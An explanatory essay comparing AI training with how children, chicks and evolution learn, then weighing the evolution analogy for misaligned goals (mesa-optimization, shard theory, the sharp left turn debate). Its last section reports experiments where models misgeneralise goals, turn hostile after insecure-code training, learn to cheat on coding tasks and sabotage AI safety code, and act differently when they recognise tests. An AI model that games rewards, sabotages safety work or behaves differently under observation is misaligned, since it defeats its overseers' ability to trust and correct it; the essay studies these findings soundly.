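Children also see, touch and move. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That makes 115 trillion bytes, about twice the 60 trillion in Llama 3's training text at four bytes per token. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes add little information. Children born blind also learn to talk, so learning language can't depend on visual input.

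Zador counted labels instead of bytes when he compared a child with a network that answers questions about pictures. He took a year to be 10⁷ seconds, so the network's 10⁷ labelled examples seemed equivalent to a year of asking a question every second. A year actually has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the child could ask that many questions in 116 days without sleep, or in nearly eight months if she was awake for 12 hours a day.

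Even with the correction, children can't be learning mainly from labels, because no child gets answers at that rate. But pre-training doesn't need human labels either, so the amount of text a language model needs is a different problem from the one Zador described.

### Training on a child's amount of language

A fairer test trains a model on roughly as much language as a child gets. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, has one track for models trained on at most 100 million words and another for at most 10 million. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

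GPT-BERT, the best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, scored 81% on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Models apparently don't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar in this test.

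Rarer constructions are harder for language models to learn. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Small GPT-2 models hardly beat chance on questions like this, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. BabyLM models also stay close to chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world. A child could get much of that knowledge by handling things, and adding pictures to the training data hasn't yet made up for the lack of that experience. No entry in BabyLM's picture-and-text track in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' baseline models.

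Even these models get more practice than the word limits suggest, because they can train on the same text repeatedly. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of reading a thousand-word article ten times, which uses a thousand words of text but gives ten thousand words of exposure. Since 2025 the rules have capped exposure at ten times the size of the text, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, or 20 times what a child hears by age five. More passes over the text improved scores in the 2024 round. A child may replay some memories but probably doesn't replay every sentence ten times.

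Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and changing that share has had no consistent effect on scores across studies. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children compute differently. It could also mean that BLiMP is too easy a test to show what speech to children contributes.

Progress has slowed on the larger track. In 2025 the highest average language score among new entries there was 58.4, below the best score of 63.0 for GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. On the smaller track, the winner beat the baseline by one point. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the limit of 100 million words for the current round and extends the competition beyond English.

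### One child's eyes and ears

Vong and colleagues trained a network on what a single child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

One part of the network turned frames into vectors, and another turned utterances into vectors. Training moved the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if the two had occurred at the same time, and farther apart otherwise. The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures and checked which picture's vector was closest to the word's.

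| Network | Frames from the child's life, 22 concepts | Objects on white backgrounds, 64 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the child's recordings** | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| **The same, with frames and speech shuffled** | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| **CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images** | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| **Guessing** | 25% | 25% |

The network nearly matched CLIP, which was trained on far more data, on pictures from the child's own surroundings. It did much worse on unfamiliar pictures, where CLIP was almost perfect. The experiment shows that a simple method can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, but not that it learns them as flexibly as a child does.

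Vong and colleagues also found that one labelled picture was at least as useful as seven examples from ordinary speech, because people often talk about things the child isn't looking at.

The network had some advantages over the child. It received written words instead of sound, went through the recordings many times, and benefited from the child's choices about where to look and what to pick up. But it saw only still frames and couldn't act, which probably made verbs harder to learn. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work using about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to connect words with objects, so the first result wasn't peculiar to one family.

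### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can with chicks, which need no parental care. In experiments by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, turning through 60 degrees on a screen. Afterwards they could recognise the object from new viewpoints.

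*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video game engine. The researchers moved a simulated animal around it, recorded what the animal would see, and trained convolutional networks on the images. The networks solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks, and the researchers concluded that the networks were no more "data hungry" than the chicks. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about Transformers, which start with fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. The Transformers learned by treating views close together in time as related.

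The match is less complete than it sounds, because the networks and the chicks are tested differently. Researchers train a simple classifier on a network's activations, using labelled images, whereas a chick has to show what it knows by walking towards one screen or another. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) required artificial agents to do that too. The agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, as chicks do, but most recognised it only from familiar angles. It seems that networks can extract enough information from a chick's visual experience, but that these agents didn't learn to use it as a chick does.

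*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the chicks' learning from a single object "one-shot", but a chick can see that object many times. If it looked once a second for 12 hours a day, it would get about 300,000 views in a week. Even a network trained on the same amount of data would not have the same start, because the chick hatches with a visual system that evolution has shaped.

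### From rival analogies to rival forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors, to forecast how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

| Anchor | What training has to reproduce | Rough calculation | FLOPs |
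|---|---|---|---|
| **Lifetime** | One person's learning up to adulthood | 10¹⁵ per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years | 10²⁴ |
| **Genome** | A search for a good genome | About 10⁹ lifetimes of 10²⁴ each | 10³³ |
| **Evolution** | The activity of all our ancestors' nervous systems and those of animals alive alongside them | 10²⁵ per second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime figure in the first row depends on a guess about how much computation the brain does per second. In a companion report, Joseph Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second plausible, so the figure could be a hundred times too high or too low.

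For the genome anchor, Cotra supposed that the trained system would have about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Evolution gets its feedback slowly, because it takes a whole life to find out how well a set of genes works. The table simplifies her method to about one lifetime per byte. The evolution anchor assumes no such shortcut and counts the animals themselves, most of them tiny worms. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, but the multiplication comes to 10⁴¹.)

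The choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors changes the estimate by a factor of 10¹⁷. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates for a network about as powerful as a brain, based on how much data artificial networks need.

Byrnes defended the lifetime anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He applied his "genome = code" table to estimating computation, arguing that if engineers write a learning algorithm like the brain's, they have done evolution's job themselves, and the computer has to carry out only the learning that follows.

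Companies passed the lifetime figure long ago. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly 40 times that figure, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the model couldn't do everything an adult can. Byrnes answers this objection by saying that AI needs the right algorithm, not more computation. His answer is consistent, but it makes the lifetime anchor hard to test until someone finds that algorithm.

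Cotra's overall forecast put the most likely dates around the 2050s, which now looks late to many people. According to Astral Codex Ten, her main error was underestimating the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms, and had little to do with biology. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. She had based her estimate of algorithmic improvement mostly on one study of image classifiers, and admitted that she had spent little time on the estimate. When John Crox put newer growth figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

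This shows that her growth rates were too low, but not which anchor was best. Astral Codex Ten points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so the average is close to the estimate for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. Known training runs have still used far less computation than the genome and evolution anchors estimate. If one of those runs produced AGI, both estimates would be too high.

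One reason children need fewer words may be that their brains do more computation per word. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for every word a child hears by age five, roughly a thousand times as many as Meta's computers performed per word. Much of that computation is used for seeing and moving, but a brain may also learn more from each sentence by processing it more.

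### Matching the comparison to the question

A test of whether brains have a better learning rule should give both learners the same data, the same number of passes through it and the same starting knowledge. The chick and head-camera studies come close to matching the data but not the starting knowledge. A child who outperforms a BabyLM model could have a better learning rule, better starting knowledge or more useful experience, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

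A comparison of how much it took to produce each learner has to include evolution on the human side. On the model's side, it then has to include the many failed designs that engineers tried, as well as the model's own training run. The training text also came from people, so a language model gets some of the benefit of human evolution without going through it. No total in words or FLOPs measures that well, and the factor of 15 in the first table is only a rough indication.

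For a company deciding whether a finished model can learn a new job, the fair test is to give the model and a new employee the same instructions and examples, then compare how well each works that day and a month later. The amount of data and computation used in pre-training is irrelevant to that decision.

The ability to learn from such examples may require a lot of pre-training. Charpentier and colleagues found that their small models had too little data for robust in-context learning, and cited evidence that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 40 to 75 times what a child hears by age five. But Wang, Jiang and colleagues, who devised the "dax" test, also trained a small model from scratch on the amount of speech a child hears, with repeated practice at working out a word's use from a few examples. It became about as good at this as a much larger model with ordinary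 pre-training, so the amount of data a network needs also depends on the task it is trained on.

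## What each comparison implies for the goals and abilities of trained systems

The comparisons lead to different expectations about a trained system's goals and how suddenly its abilities could grow. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. If training is like evolution, engineers who train a system towards one aim may get a system with different aims. If training is like learning within a lifetime, the closest parallel is an upbringing, which shapes what a person wants more directly than evolution does but doesn't guarantee the result either.

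### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. A bottle cap isn't one, however well it keeps water in, because its designer did all the searching. A trained network might become an optimizer too, if it learns to compare possible plans and choose the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and calls its objective the mesa-objective. Engineers choose the base objective, which training uses to score the network, but they don't choose the mesa-objective. If the network plans perfectly, the two are related like this:

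$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

Training searches for the weights whose behaviour scores best on the engineers' objective. The network itself behaves in whatever way best serves its own objective, called the mesa-objective. Because training scores only behaviour, it does not favour either of two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

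Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward, but they will go to different places in a maze with a blue door and a red chair. If 5% of the training doors had been blue, the agent that seeks red things would have failed in those mazes, and training could have corrected it.

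Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how a trained system's goals can differ from what it was trained for. People plan ahead, but mostly for things like food, comfort and company, not for more copies of their genes. Pursuing these substitutes takes much less thought. A child who feels pain simply avoids stubbing a toe, while a child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. They call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny, but it does show that such a mismatch is possible.

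Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more heavily on evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says they use it to argue against the idea that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. The summary also compares predicting a model's behaviour from its weights to predicting a person's behaviour from their DNA, the same pairing as in the LessWrong table.

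Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but their descendants invented Oreos and Doritos. The small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once technology gave them more options. He expects that an AI's helpfulness today may similarly fail to carry over.

An obvious objection is that many people do want children. On the book's website, *A lot of people want kids* answers that sperm banks have to pay their donors, that birth rates are falling, and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, two writers on AI, have argued that natural selection should be judged by the whole species, and that humans are numerous and mostly still want children. They can all be right about the facts, because they disagree about what counts as success. The history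 of evolution can't settle that disagreement, because evolution has no stated aim to measure success against.

To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs at least five premises:

- A trained system pursues aims of its own and is more than a collection of habits.
- Several different aims would score equally well in training.
- Training often produces one of the unintended aims.
- The system later meets situations in which its aim and the intended one call for different actions.
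- Nobody notices and corrects the difference in time.

People arguably satisfy all five premises with respect to evolution. That shows the combination can occur, but not how likely it is in a neural network. The last premise is especially doubtful for neural networks because people supervise their training, whereas nobody supervised evolution. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested selective breeding as a closer comparison, since a breeder can keep checking that the animals are docile and choose parents accordingly.

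### Genes as an indirect way to set goals

Hubinger and colleagues themselves note a difference between evolution and machine learning. For early humans to want genetic fitness, their genes would have had to supply the ideas of DNA and inheritance, since nothing they saw or touched would have taught them about either. But a language model reads a great deal about what people want, including what they want from AI. It therefore has the relevant concepts, which early humans lacked, though it may still not adopt those wishes as its own.

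Pope objects to the analogy more broadly. Selection can influence an animal's goals only by changing genes that set up its learning, including its rewards. The animal then learns for years without further influence from selection. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce a model's decisions, and it can do so after every batch of examples. If a model insults a user during training, the next step can make insults less likely, whereas selection could make insults less common among people only if those who insult others had fewer descendants.

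Pope also disputes that ancestral and modern people show how a system trained in one environment behaves when deployed in another. He regards them as the results of separate training runs. A person who grows up with ice cream gets rewards from eating it and learns to seek it out, while a hunter-gatherer had different experiences and learned different preferences.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats modern diets as direct evidence about deployed models. It doesn't remove the problem with the red doors, because gradient descent can change every weight in that agent, but nothing in its training favors doors over red things. Direct access to the weights makes a mistake easier to correct only if the mistake appears in training. Pope claims only that lifetime learning is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

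A theory he developed with Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, explains in more detail how rewards could shape values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time this creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. A person's values would then be a collection of such influences instead of a single objective. If networks learn values this way, the first premise may be only partly true of them, and what a model was doing when it received a reward may matter as much as what the engineers meant to reward.

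### What a genome can and cannot point to

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The engineers may be confident that the AI will learn what a tree is, but before training they can't write code that reads off how many trees it believes there are, because they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. The genome has the same difficulty with a learned concept such as death. Byrnes argued that it would also have this difficulty with looming shapes in the visual cortex.

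Turner concludes that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, their family or a person of higher status. But the genome can attach circuits to cells whose positions it determines, such as the ones carrying signals out of the retina. An innate detector for cute faces is therefore feasible and could trigger a reward.

Turner doubts that an innate circuit could find the concept of a person by checking the same place in every brain, because the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. Such a circuit would miss the concept in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. He allows that evolution might have found another way, but thinks it unlikely. He put the chance that the genome can reach several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then 8%, and finally 3%.

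Genes could affect what someone comes to value by changing how quickly particular brain regions learn or how strongly they respond to rewards, without identifying any learned concept. So twin studies, which suggest that people's values are partly heritable, don't necessarily show that genes specify those values directly. Mathematical ability is partly heritable too, although our ancestors never had to do algebra.

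One reader objected that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what older circuits will do, so merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates an ancient fear response. Turner agreed he should have discussed this, but knew of no evidence that such learning gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

Both of them could be largely right if the brain has what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learned predictors that connect the concept of a spider with an innate flinch, because the genome then never has to find the concept itself. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk gives laughter as another example. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit makes a young animal laugh when there are slight signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles it. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in rats. A child's brain could learn to predict that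 reaction in more and more abstract situations, from peekaboo to jokes.

Innate signals can also build on one another. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues described a computer model of an infant that starts with a simple detector for things that make other things move, which are mostly hands. Once the model recognises hands, it can learn where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

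Turner's argument therefore implies that a designer can influence what a learner values, but only indirectly and in a way that depends on what the learner experiences. The same innate reaction may become linked to different concepts in different people. Likewise, a designer who chooses a system's rewards may not foresee which concepts the system will connect with them.

### A designer in place of evolution

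In his 2025 review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He thinks a similar warning holds without the comparison to evolution. He imagines a minor god called Ev who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, makes some adjustments and leaves.

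When Ev returns in 2025, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs that suppress the appetite she gave them. The drives she gave people still work, but people have invented ways to satisfy or override them that she never considered. In this story, Ev corresponds to the programmers and within-lifetime learning to training, as in Byrnes's table. Someone who rejects the comparison between training and evolution can therefore still worry about unintended goals.

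Unlike Ev, engineers can inspect a system, test it and continue to supervise it. Byrnes thinks supervision would make a big difference for as long as people keep up with what the system is doing. He has less confidence in testing before release, because a system that keeps inventing things will eventually have options that no test covered.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that good intentions may extend further than abilities. People often know what they want long before anyone can bring it about. Most people don't know how to make a super-plague, but they firmly oppose making one. A model that learned such preferences could apply them to actions it can't yet take. A commenter on Byrnes's review added that models learn from court cases, philosophy and millions of personal stories, which describe human wishes in far more detail than a few innate drives do.

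Byrnes replies that this works only if the model is strongly motivated to act on those preferences and stays that way as its understanding changes. The commenter's point is good evidence that models can know what people want. But we can't learn from Ev's story or the richness of the training text how durable a model's motives are.

### Why human abilities grew so quickly

In 2022, Soares made a second argument from evolution. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, but human abilities have grown enormously. He expects that an AI's abilities may also start to generalise far beyond its training, and that its good behaviour won't generalise with them, which he called a "sharp left turn". Yudkowsky says this might happen because reality "hits back" at false beliefs. A system that misunderstands physics will make predictions that fail, but a system with unintended goals can be right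 about everything and succeed at what it tries to do.

Pope's explanation of the human case has little to do with a sudden improvement in brains. He argues that learning began to accumulate once culture could carry some of it from one generation to the next. He estimates how much faster this is than genetic evolution by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates. Selection makes one update in the same time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, the ratio is

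$$\frac{1.2\times10^{9}}{10^{4}}\approx 10^{5}$$

so culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

The calculation treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative. Pope thinks this is conservative, because brains probably learn more efficiently than selection does. But many updates record things of no lasting use, such as where someone left their shoes, and many people learn the same facts. Selection also acts on many genes across a whole population. Even if his figure were 1,000 times too high for these reasons, culture would still be 100 times faster, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

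Pope argues that engineers already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of short-lived learners, and that a language model has access to accumulated culture from the beginning. He therefore expects engineers to find no untapped gain comparable to the billion-fold difference between learning in brains and natural selection.

Frozen weights complicate this, because a deployed model also loses most of what it works out. A model that processed a trillion tokens a day would process 365 trillion in a year, about 24 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. If someone found a way for it to learn from all of them, its abilities might improve quickly. But a factor of 24 is far smaller than a factor of a billion, which supports Pope's view that any jump would be smaller than the human one.

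He doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out new data and train on it. He considers the second riskier, because repeated training on a model's own choices could gradually move it away from human values. But he thinks researchers can study both processes in existing systems and shouldn't assume that either will repeat human history.

### Learning without new data from people

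Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out part of what made culture powerful. People have to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. He accepts that language models take part in the sharing, but in January 2025 he argued that public models couldn't yet do the whole process to any significant degree.

His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could improve by itself because the rules of chess always determine who has won. Software that checks formal proofs can do the same job for mathematics. Law, military strategy and business have no such check, so people have to judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they know, a skill that also improves with practice.

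Pope has acknowledged that a system can train itself wherever it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how far this can go without new evidence. Pope expects an AI to need data from each new field, just as scientists need experiments. Byrnes argues that some scientists learn much more than others from the same measurements because they understand more, and that a lack of such understanding is usually what limits progress.

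He calls the arrival of this kind of open-ended learning the sharp left turn. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. His description of current models is now partly out of date. Their rapid progress in mathematics suggests that they have become better at finding and judging ideas, but published methods still can't make them reliably retain what they learn. The human example shows that open-ended learning is possible, but not whether language models will acquire it gradually, suddenly or at all.

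### Testing the premises on models

Researchers have tested some premises of the evolution argument directly, so those premises no longer need an analogy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles but was apparently pursuing the wrong goal. This confirms that several goals can score equally well in training and that training can produce an unintended one. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common, much as a few blue doors would have helped in the maze.

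Studies from 2025 show that training a language model in one setting can affect its behaviour in others. In work published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

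Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider bad behaviour, though it continued to cheat.

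Both experiments suggest that what a model learns from an example depends on what the behaviour seems to mean in context. In this respect, training is more like an upbringing than like natural selection, since a child may also learn different lessons from the same act depending on whether it is playful or serious. The findings also complicate Pope's expectation that rewarding an action mainly encourages similar actions in similar circumstances, because a model may treat insecure code and hostile advice as similar when its engineers don't.

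These results are weaker evidence about the first premise. A model that gives hostile answers to one question in five might have a lasting aim, several conflicting tendencies or a habit of playing a villain. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can check whether it pursues the same result by different means, over long tasks and when doing so reduces its reward. They can also look for representations of the aim in its activations. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not show what they would do elsewhere.

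The hardest thing to test is whether a model's motives would last as it learned. In a direct experiment, researchers would let a model keep updating its weights for months in a closed setting, without new data from people, and measure its abilities and behaviour at regular intervals. If its abilities levelled off, that would support Pope's view that new fields require new data. If they kept growing, the measurements would show whether its behaviour also changed.
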